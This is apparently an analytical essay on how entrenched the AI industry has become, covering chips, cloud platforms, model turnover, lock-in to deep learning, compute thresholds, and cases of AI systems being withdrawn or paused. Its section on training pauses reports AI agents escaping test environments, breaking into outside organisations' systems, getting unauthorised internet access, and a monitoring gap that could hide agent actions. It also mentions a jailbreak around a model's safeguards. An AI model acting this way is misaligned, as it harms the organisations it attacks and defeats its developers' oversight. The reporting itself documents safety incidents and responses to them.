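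The illustration also shows how fast this kind of entrenchment wears off. After five years the chips are worth nothing and the buildings are worth $30 billion, so the original investment has lost 70 percent of its value. The company stays committed only because it keeps buying. If a government limited only new purchases, companies would lose much less of what they have already invested than if it also restricted existing equipment, and nearly all of today's chips would reach the end of their accounting lives within about six years. Most of the equipment is still new, though. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' lifetime capital spending at just over $2 trillion, and roughly a quarter of that came in the first nine months of 2026.

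### Cloud and distribution platforms

The cloud business that Brookings found so concentrated is growing fast. Microsoft's Azure grew by 48 percent in a year, to $33.2 billion a quarter, and Google Cloud by 103 percent, to $30.7 billion. Customers are also making bigger commitments. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* says Google Cloud signed more deals worth over $1 billion in 2025 than in the previous three years combined.

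Cloud customers rarely buy AI by itself. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that when customers spend more on AI they also buy more storage, networking and ordinary computing, and that he expects this link to strengthen. He has an interest in saying so, but the link is plausible, and it is the interdependence that Collingridge described. A company that moves its AI to another cloud may also have to move its data and much of its other software. Its choice of cloud can also limit which models it can use. In 2025, customers could get Google's Gemini models only from Google, while Anthropic sold its models through several clouds.

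Most people encounter AI through products they already used. Google has added AI summaries and a conversational mode to its search engine, and its chief executive describes the result as a single search experience (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Circle to Search, which lets people search for something on their phone's screen, is available on more than 580 million Android devices. Microsoft sells its Copilot assistant with its office software, and LaC News24 attributes 17 percent growth in Microsoft's business subscriptions to Copilot.

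These numbers are better evidence of reach than of dependence. A feature can be available on a phone whose owner never uses it, and a company's count of AI users may include people who never decided to use AI. But this built-in access also makes the platforms important, because people who use an assistant within a search page or word processor have no separate subscription to cancel, and a rival has to persuade them to go somewhere else.

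The platform owners are under pressure too. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) notes early signs that people are using traditional search less as they turn to language models. Google's AI features have kept its search engine relevant, but The Business Times reports that their popularity has hurt the profitability of search. Google could technically remove the features, but it would risk losing those searches to a chatbot.

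### Models

The leading model changes far more often than the leading chip company or cloud provider. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one capabilities index. The lead on that index changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Earlier leads lasted longer. Using a different index, Demirer and colleagues find that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each stayed on top for about a year.

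Customers moved almost as quickly, at least on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. The ten most popular models there in December 2025 accounted for about 60 percent of all use, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic's share of use peaked at 50 percent early in the year, Google's passed 40 percent by midyear, and xAI took considerable share from both after releasing a cheap programming model in August.

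OpenRouter is close to the best case for switching, because its business is to make switching easy. Its customers are disproportionately young companies, and nearly half of their recent use was for programming. Lisk (2026), who studies substitution on OpenRouter, also warns that it is only one part of the market.

Researchers' conclusions about switching have changed as their data improved. Using OpenRouter data, *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that new models win their users within weeks and that apps commonly use several models at once. A December 2025 study by Fradkin and his co-authors replaces that preliminary analysis and adds records of individual firms from Microsoft's Azure. On Azure, however, more than half of firms used only one model in any given month. The share using several grew from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025, but most of these firms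 still relied on a single model for over 90 percent of their use. The researchers think firms were mostly experimenting with the others. Azure's only widely used models in that period came from OpenAI, so a firm could change models there without changing developers.

Prices also suggest that customers are less mobile than the turnover implies. For the same test scores, open-weight models were nearly 90 percent cheaper than closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. If buyers cared only about price and test scores and could move freely, they would have left the closed models in large numbers. Instead, the open models' share of use on OpenRouter rose to 45 percent in August 2025 and fell back to 25 percent by December. Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations. The tests may miss qualities that customers pay for, or customers may distrust the cheaper models because of their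 reputation, privacy or customer support. Only the second would be a cost of switching, and the data can't separate them. (Whether open weights free a customer from its vendor is a separate matter, which depends on who can run them.)

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) uses a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question. Their tastes differ mainly over style, such as tone, length and formatting. But they give up nothing by picking an unfamiliar model there, so the comparisons leave out the saved conversations and habits that might keep a person with one chatbot.

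The group of companies competing for the lead is also fairly stable. Demirer and colleagues counted ten closed-model developers on OpenRouter in both April and December 2025, while the number of open-model developers grew to 75. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, most of the demand came from people who had been using an older Sonnet. Much of the apparent switching is therefore customers moving to a newer model from the same company.

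### Users and firms

According to figures that Gholami and colleagues cite, nearly 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by the end of 2024, and about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week by mid-2025. In October 2026, Google claimed that Gemini had a billion users. Firms have adopted AI more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent over eight months, according to figures cited in August 2026 in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*.

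None of these figures measures dependence. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week, and would hardly miss it, counts the same as a firm that has dismissed its translators and runs every document through a model. How hard it would be to stop depends on how far people have reorganised their work around AI, but adoption surveys mostly measure whether they use it at all.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) suggests why firms might use AI widely and still put off reorganising. Tewari works at a venture capital firm, and the argument is a mathematical model, not a study of actual companies. In the model, a firm pays a one-off, unrecoverable cost to build AI into its operations, including new controls, connections to its data and changes to how people work. When better AI models arrive, the installed system captures only part of the improvement unless the firm rebuilds it.

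Suppose, with invented numbers, that integration costs 8 and today's AI models bring in 10 per period. If next period's models will be worth three times as much, a firm that waits to integrate earns 30 − 8 = 22. A firm that integrates now earns 10 − 8 = 2 in the first period. In the second, it earns 10 plus whatever part of the improvement, worth 20, its system can capture. Its total is higher than the waiting firm's only if it captures more than half of the improvement. If the models' value only doubled, integrating now would be better as long as the firm captured any of the improvement. Faster progress can therefore give firms a reason to wait, and a firm that waits has less to lose if a government changes the rules.

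A cheap trial can be better than either, if what the firm learns from it will be useful later. Tewari also shows that a firm should integrate sooner when its system is modular, meaning that it can replace the AI model without changing the rest. Modularity makes the firm less dependent on any one developer, but it also makes integration a safer investment. This encourages the firm to build more of its work around AI, which can make it harder to stop using AI later.

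### Old markets and slow adoption

Observers disagree about whether the AI industry's important choices have already been made. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that many have. AI companies train models on data from the web, social media and data brokers, using cloud infrastructure, and people reach those models through search engines, browsers, app stores and voice assistants. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that the United States never properly regulated any of these markets. They adapt the programming term "technical debt", which describes how hasty software fixes make every later change harder. "Regulatory debt" builds up similarly when a government keeps applying laws written for other industries and purposes.

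Ramzanali and Lenhart trace the debt to computerised records. In 1965 the Johnson administration proposed a single federal database, but the proposal failed after witnesses warned Congress about privacy. In 1973 a government committee recommended principles of fair information practice, including a right to see and correct one's own records. The Privacy Act of 1974 adopted them, but only for federal agencies. As deregulation became popular, Congress regulated private companies only through a series of narrow laws, such as one that protects video rental records. Ramzanali and Lenhart conclude that laws for a few frontier developers may be necessary but will be "wholly incomplete", and they want a new expert agency to cover safety testing, competition and data protection.

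This history doesn't fit the Collingridge dilemma very well. People foresaw the harm while the technology was young, they had a workable remedy, and the industry that would have had to change was small. Congress chose not to apply the remedy to companies. If frontier AI follows the same course, better forecasting won't be enough to prevent harm.

The argument is weaker on how much the missing laws would have achieved. European countries adopted general privacy laws long ago, but Europeans still largely rely on the same American search engines, phones and cloud services. Competition law might have made more difference, but that is harder to show. Some harms from AI also don't depend on these older markets, such as a model helping somebody plan a cyberattack.

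Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more relaxed about timing in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, deciding to adopt them and spreading them through the economy. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, and AI affects society mainly through the later ones. Based on earlier technologies such as electricity, they expect the transformation to take decades, however quickly laboratories improve their models, which would give institutions time to adapt. They want governments to use that time to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, and they think drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would do more harm than good.

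The number of chatbot users seems to be evidence against them, but they could reply that trying a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding a hospital or a bank around one. The Census figures and Tewari's reasoning are both compatible with that larger change happening slowly.

Investment is a more serious problem for the idea that slow diffusion leaves time to steer AI. Roads and refineries grew along with driving, but AI companies are building ahead of demand. As a result, the owners, lenders and landlords who would lose from a change of course are multiplying before most firms depend on AI. If the benefits take decades, companies will have to replace their chips several times before the full returns arrive. That gives them a strong reason to speed up adoption, for instance by adding AI to products people already use. Some may also run out of money before then, in which case slow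 diffusion would weaken entrenchment in data centres without government action.

Time also helps little if nobody uses it. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, observes that private companies, rather than states, increasingly control frontier models and the computing power behind them. It doubts that governments will agree on binding international rules until the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore, perhaps after a crisis. Ramzanali and Lenhart therefore disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor partly about what a government can do with a slow decade. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe about five such decades in which Congress did very little.

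### Why models can change while the industry stays put

Replacing an AI model is easy largely because the infrastructure around it stays the same. A new model can run in existing data centres, reach customers through the same cloud account and appear on the same search page, much as each new car used the same roads and petrol.

Turnover among leading models probably also adds to entrenchment in the layers below them. A developer that can expect to lead for seven weeks has to start on the next model at once, which takes more computing power. Customers who know that a better model is coming can adopt AI without worrying much about which model they start with. The 17 changes of leader are therefore good evidence that no single model is entrenched, but they are almost no evidence of whether the industry is.

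How much this entrenchment matters to a government depends on what it wants to change. A requirement that developers test each model before release can take effect when the next model is released, with little disruption to what is already in place. Limits on total computing power, or on distributing AI through search engines and office software, would affect layers where companies have made multi-year commitments.

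| Layer | Concentration | How long commitments last | Cost of switching | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia leads, and some of its largest customers make rival chips | About six years for installed chips; most of Nvidia's supply commitments fall due by January 2028 | Engineering work, and possibly more dependence on a cloud company | An idle chip loses about a sixth of its price each year |
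| Data centres and power | Four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 | Seven to 40 years for buildings; some leases start only in 2028 or 2029 | A building can serve another tenant but cannot move | Buildings lose value slowly, but rent, interest and power contracts continue |
| Cloud and distribution platforms | Three companies have about two-thirds of cloud computing; Google and Microsoft also control major routes to users | Multiyear contracts for large customers, and habits with no end date for everyone else | High for a business that must also move its data and software | A platform can remove an AI feature but may lose users to chatbots |
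| Models | About ten developers of closed models on OpenRouter | Weeks or months at the top | Low on OpenRouter, though most firms on Azure concentrated on one model | Low for one model with a good substitute, unknown for all of them at once |
| Applications and users | Hundreds of millions of people, and about a fifth of American firms | From a single question to the life of a business process | Low in a modular system, otherwise much of the integration cost again | Small for casual users, unmeasured for firms that have reorganised around AI |

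## What the record of AI research shows about lock-in to deep learning and scaling

Most of the AI chips and data centres that companies are buying serve one approach to AI, deep learning, which trains neural networks to find patterns in huge numbers of examples. These networks pass data through many layers of simple arithmetic. Scaling means making them more capable by adding parameters, data and computation. The AI Now Institute sees path dependence here, which can arise even if the early choice was not the best one. If the institute is right, governments may be able to change how companies test and sell AI but have little influence over what kind of AI they build.

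### How a technology gets locked in

The economist Brian Arthur gave the best-known explanation of path dependence. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) describes people choosing between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), mentions the 1890s contest between steam, electric and petrol engines to power the motor car.

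Suppose people arrive one at a time, in random order, and each must choose technology A or B. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each person who adopts a technology adds 1 to its value for later adopters, for instance because engineers learn from its use.

At first everyone follows their own taste. Suppose five people have chosen A and two have chosen B. To a newcomer who prefers B, B is worth 10 + 2 = 12 and A is worth 8 + 5 = 13. She chooses A, and so does everyone after her, because each choice adds to A's lead. This happens whenever A leads by more than 2, and B can win in the same way.

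*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats adoption as a random walk, in which A's lead over its rival rises or falls by one with each adopter until one technology is locked in. With these numbers, lock-in takes nine adopters on average if indifferent adopters follow their own taste. The two technologies start with equal chances of winning, but if the first adopter chooses A, its chance rises to two-thirds.

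The winner need not be the better technology. Suppose each adopter of B would add 2 to its value, while each adopter of A still adds 1. If the first three people all prefer A, which has a probability of one in eight, everyone will choose A forever. After 100 adopters, A is worth 108 to someone with a natural preference for B. B would be worth 210 to her if the same 100 people had chosen it, but with no adopters it is worth only 10. A government could have changed her mind with a subsidy of just over 1 after the first three adopters, but after 100 the subsidy would have to be more than 98.

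Arthur concludes that small early accidents can decide the outcome, which can be inefficient, hard to predict and hard to change with modest incentives. The unpredictability and resistance to change are much like the two halves of the Collingridge dilemma. But the model also suggests that people who use A learn only about A, so B's potential stays unknown however long they wait.

Some of Arthur's assumptions fit AI badly. In his model, nobody owns a technology or can promote it, adopters keep whatever they chose, and popularity adds value without limit. If the benefit of popularity stopped growing at 2 in the example, no lead would be large enough to make anyone choose against their own taste. Popularity can also make a technology less attractive. Arthur mentions hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out, and technologies like that tend to share a market.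 Deep learning may also become less attractive in some ways as it spreads, since its users compete for the same chips and electricity.

### Why deep learning won

Computing hardware can give one research approach an advantage over others, much as early adopters can for one technology. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title as a term for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals.

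Unsuitable hardware held back deep learning itself for decades. By 1963 researchers had invented backpropagation, which adjusts a neural network's connections to reduce its errors, and by 1988 they had rediscovered it twice. But neural networks depend on multiplying matrices, or large grids of numbers, and ordinary processors were slow at this because data had to pass through a single channel to and from memory. Graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, could do many of these multiplications at once. Researchers started using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two such cores and four GPUs.

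Software and education also favoured the older approach. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers tried to write down knowledge and reasoning as explicit rules. The programming languages LISP and Prolog suited that work, and universities expected AI students to master one or both. Anyone building a neural network had to write much of the software in lower-level languages. The special-purpose AI computers of the 1980s mostly favoured logic programs too.

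Today's hardware favours deep learning. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a 2017 image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, which are optimised for the usual matrix arithmetic. By her 2020 figures, a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years to develop, and it makes commercial sense only if its intended use will last more than three years. So although companies replace their chips every few years, they have good reason to buy new ones that do the same kind of arithmetic.

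Researchers' incentives also contribute to lock-in. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) cites an economic model by Daron Acemoglu in which researchers work on the dominant technology even when society would benefit from keeping an alternative alive. A researcher who keeps working on a neglected idea sets back her own career, while other people get most of the benefit if the idea proves useful.

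This history also shows that lock-in can end. Rule-based AI had the funding, the programming languages and the trained students, but deep learning still displaced it. However, deep learning took about three decades to gain wide acceptance, and its hardware came from the video game industry, which had no stake in the dispute. A new approach that needs different hardware may not find such a supplier, because Nvidia now earns most of its money from data centres, not video games.

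Hooker admits it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Capsule networks, for example, might have failed on any chip. She also expected hardware designers to accommodate some techniques that existing chips handled badly, as long as enough people agreed the techniques were useful. Her evidence that hardware delayed deep learning is strong, but her evidence that it is holding back something better now is much weaker.

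### Has AI research become narrower?

Klinger and colleagues tried to measure the diversity of AI research. They used category and vocabulary to pick out the AI papers from 1.84 million posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a public archive of preprints. An algorithm then sorted the words in the abstracts into several hundred topics. They measured diversity in three ways. Balance measures how evenly papers are spread across topics. Weitzman diversity measures how different the topics are from one another, regardless of how many papers each has. The Rao-Stirling index combines the two by multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adding the results. For two topics with equal shares and a distance of 0.8, the index is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. If one topic has 90 percent of the papers, the index falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072.

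Two measures of diversity, balance and the Rao-Stirling index, rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. A third, Weitzman diversity, changed more smoothly and mostly levelled off earlier. This is evidence that AI research stopped becoming more varied and perhaps began to narrow slightly. Papers involving companies were less varied than others on all three measures and received about twice as many citations on average. Some of the leading American universities that often collaborate with companies also had fairly narrow research interests. But the study can't show that companies caused the rest of the field to narrow.

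Topic diversity is also a poor test of lock-in to a method. It rose fastest while deep learning was taking over, because researchers were applying deep learning to more problems. A neural network that reads X-rays and one that translates French count as different topics, even if they work in almost the same way. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that measures based on shares may underestimate the range of ideas in a fast-growing field, and that some variety may reflect researchers who lack the skills or equipment to use better methods.

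Later studies of computer science as a whole find clearer signs of narrowing. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025 and measured how unevenly attention was spread across keywords. Its measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 when all keywords get equal attention and approaches 1 when a few get nearly all of it. The coefficient stayed flat until 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the vocabulary of pairs of papers and found that computer science papers became steadily more alike from 2015 to 2025, though slightly more slowly after 2021. Papers in mathematics and physics showed no such trend.

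These studies disagree about timing: Lu and colleagues find a sudden break in 2017, while Bekkerman and colleagues find a nearly linear trend that started earlier. Neither study separates AI research from the rest of computer science. AI grew from 40 percent of computer science papers in 2017 to over 55 percent in 2025, which alone would make computer science look more uniform even if AI research were as varied as ever.

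Lu and colleagues also report that 54 percent of researchers' moves between subfields ended in AI. This doesn't necessarily mean a large net movement into AI, because moves into it could have made up as much as half of the total even if equally many researchers had been leaving. They argue that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas that the next one will need. Yet by their own measure, which counts new nouns in abstracts as new ideas, AI still produces more new ideas than other fields do. They say the evidence for a decline since large language models arrived is too thin to be definitive.

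Someone who reads only conference papers will overestimate how far deep learning has displaced other AI research. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, found that papers about language models at five leading conferences rose from fewer than 340 a year before 2023 to 3,720 in 2025, about 19 percent of that year's total. But *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) finds that conferences favour deep learning, while journals give more attention to older subjects such as expert systems.

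### Change within deep learning

Deep learning researchers have been quick to abandon one design for another. In 2016, recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, featured in 43 percent of the language research papers examined in *Citations Are Late* (2026). By 2022 their share had fallen to 7 percent, while that of Transformers, the design behind today's language models, had risen from nothing to 47 percent. Diffusion models, used mainly to generate images, rose almost as suddenly. Khanbayov and Kurban found almost no papers on them before 2021 and about 2,100 in 2025.

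Developers have also changed how they use computation, relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers or actions and training strengthens the successful ones, and letting finished models compute for longer on hard problems. Khanbayov and Kurban list this run-time computation, along with software agents and world models, among the topics that may grow quickly by 2028. In a test on past data, only 27 percent of the topics their method flagged later surged, though that was twice the 13.5 percent rate for all topics.

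So the field isn't locked in to one network design, or to making progress only through ever-larger initial training runs. But the new methods still use neural networks and much of the same hardware and software. The change from recurrent networks to Transformers supports Hooker's argument, because Transformers can process all the words of a training text in parallel, and GPUs are good at parallel computation. Any lock-in is stronger for the arithmetic that the chips perform than for the methods that researchers build on it.

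### Money for rival approaches

Investors are funding some alternatives. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 after 12 years. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he regards large language models as a dead end. His company, AMI Labs, is developing world models, which learn to predict how the physical world changes and what an action will do. Observer's *Yann LeCun's Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026) reports that the seed round valued AMI at $3.5 billion before the new money, and that two other world-model companies, World Labs and General Intuition, had recently raised $1 billion and $134 million.

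AMI started with about a dozen employees and doesn't expect quick revenue, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*. In Arthur's model, a technology with so few users would have no chance, because each adopter considers only what it is worth today. But investors can pay for what it might be worth later. Their money works like the subsidy in the example, which suggests that language models have not shut out every rival.

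Still, the three companies' $2.2 billion is only about 0.3 percent of the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan for this year. The comparison is rough, since a young research company doesn't need dozens of data centres. The "world model" label may also spread faster than the research. In Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicts that within six months every company will call itself a world-model company to raise money.

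World models are also a limited test of lock-in to deep learning, because LeCun's approach still trains neural networks and Nvidia is one of his investors. His approach is a real alternative to language models, but its success would show only that researchers can change direction within deep learning, as they have before. An approach that ran badly on Nvidia's chips would be a harder test, but none of these three companies is known for pursuing one.

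Governments could fund more unusual research, but Klinger and colleagues point out several obstacles. Governments, too, want quick economic results, which tempts them to support whatever works best now. They struggle to tell a promising neglected idea from a bad one, and most public research budgets are small compared with those of the large technology companies.

Language models have kept improving on benchmarks as developers scaled them up. This shows that deep learning was worth pursuing, but not that it was the best choice. In the worked example, A also improves with every adopter, whether or not B would have been better. Nobody has tested what another approach would have achieved with the same money, chips and people. Researchers may have converged on deep learning because it is better for most purposes, so the field hasn't necessarily lost anything valuable.

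### What this means for compute thresholds

Some AI laws depend on the current approach continuing because they use compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which a law's duties apply to a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's frontier AI law applies to models above 10²⁶. The reasoning is that models trained with more computation can generally do more, including more that is dangerous.

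A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just under the EU threshold, and training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over.

Run-time computation makes this total a less reliable measure of what a model can do. By a similar rule, the same model needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. An answer of 500 tokens takes 10¹⁴ operations, and 500,000 tokens of reasoning take 10¹⁷, a thousand times as many. The longer computation may solve a problem that the shorter one gets wrong, but the training total is the same. Reinforcement learning doesn't cause this problem, because it is part of training and counts toward the total under both laws.

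Better algorithms cause a different problem. Suppose, for illustration, that they halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. A capability that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations today would take 5 × 10²⁴ in two years, so a model with that capability would fall below the EU threshold. A fixed threshold can also cover too much, because as computation gets cheaper, more developers will cross it with models that are no longer near the frontier.

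Defenders of thresholds reply that training computation is only a first filter. Developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas tests of dangerous capabilities have to wait until there is a model. A threshold also spares most small developers from the rules. Defenders add that run-time computation usually helps most when the underlying model is strong, so the most capable systems are still likely to come from developers with very large training runs. Legislators have also allowed for some error. The European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, and a developer above it can argue that its model poses no such risk. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million and requires yearly advice on whether to update its definitions.

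These replies are convincing as long as the leading developers keep training very large models, but less so if somebody reaches similar capabilities another way. If a new approach needed only a hundredth of the training computation, its first dangerous model could fall below both thresholds. California would have to change its law to cover that model. The European Commission could designate it individually, but would first have to find out what it could do.

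## What happened when AI systems were withdrawn, suspended or paused

Governments and developers have blocked, removed or paused AI systems several times since 2023. These cases are more direct evidence on the power problem than company accounts. The important details in each case are who could act, how fast, what continued despite the restriction, and why the restriction ended.

### Products already in use

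Italy was the first Western country to block ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some users see other people's chat titles and payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority used emergency powers under EU privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It also objected that OpenAI did not check users' ages and had no clear legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

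Two economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, used Italy's block on ChatGPT to measure how much programmers depended on it. In their first analysis, in 2023, they found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. In a larger analysis a year later, they found instead that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Both results are weak evidence of how much harm a block would do now, because ChatGPT was only four months old at the time and Italians could still use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model.

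When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner and protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That figure understates users' attachment, because most didn't pay and so couldn't choose the model. Still, OpenAI was able to remove it once most people had got used to a substitute.

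### An export order against two new models

Anthropic offers its most advanced model as Mythos 5 to a restricted group of customers and as Fable 5, with extra safeguards, to the public. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent the company a private letter requiring it to get permission before letting any foreign national, anywhere, use either version. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both versions for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign.

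The government acted because Amazon had reported what it considered a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that would give users Mythos-level capabilities. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses. On 26 June the department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

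In return, Anthropic agreed to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for later models, according to a letter from the commerce secretary described in Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The order also affected OpenAI, which limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners at the government's request before releasing it more widely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

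A government used existing export controls to take one of the world's most capable models away from its customers, though Ghaffary and Eastland report legal doubts about using those controls to regulate access to a model. The order was relatively easy to obey because Anthropic had released Fable 5 earlier the same month. Customers had had less than two weeks to build on it, and they could go back to the Anthropic models they had used in May.

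### OpenAI's training pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gives two reasons for slowing down, the attack and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules.

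Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task where they could execute code or reach the internet, then let tasks resume one at a time as it secured them. It also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, until 28 August according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Meanwhile, smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

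In the August post, OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it monitors. That is a lot of extra computing, but a company can supply it and still have a product. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause.

On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

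Before restarting training, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that an agent could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, both organisations said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

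OpenAI has also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the October release because in internal tests the model did not reliably stick to what it was authorised to do. Customers can't use a shelved model, but the company's own staff may still use it, including for research. The July and September incidents both happened inside OpenAI's research operation, where cancelling a public launch gives little protection.

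### Anthropic's pauses and its postponed model

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, some as early as April. It halted cybersecurity evaluations run with outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it explained in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

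In the autumn, Anthropic took a larger step and postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January 2027. It wanted at least six weeks to protect the model's weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy it, and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Small-scale internal research continues, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and that it says no particular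 incident caused the training delay.

The software blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training starts. Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already told investors about postponing a training run for "more than a month" and warned that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But it points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The delay is evidence that a leading developer can postpone its next model, but not that it can give up sales of the current one.

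### Data centres that nobody has built yet

Governments have also intervened in parts of the industry that change more slowly. In August 2026, Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. Such a pause affects sites waiting for a connection but not those already drawing power.

Refusing a site doesn't always stop a project either. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a planned data centre. Annexation would have given the data centre access to city water. The developer changed the cooling system to use far less water and went ahead outside the city limits. This gave residents who were worried about water much of what they wanted, but it didn't limit the amount of computing power.

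### How the cases compare

The table leaves out the data centres, because those decisions affected construction and not an AI system.

| Case | Trigger | Who acted, and by what authority | Time from trigger to action | Duration | What kept running | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data leak, and doubts about the use of personal data | Data protection authority, under EU privacy law | 10 days | About 4 weeks | ChatGPT elsewhere; Bing's chatbot in Italy | OpenAI added privacy controls and an age check |
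| GPT-4o removed, August 2025 | Launch of GPT-5 | OpenAI, as owner | Same day | A few days | GPT-5 | Users protested |
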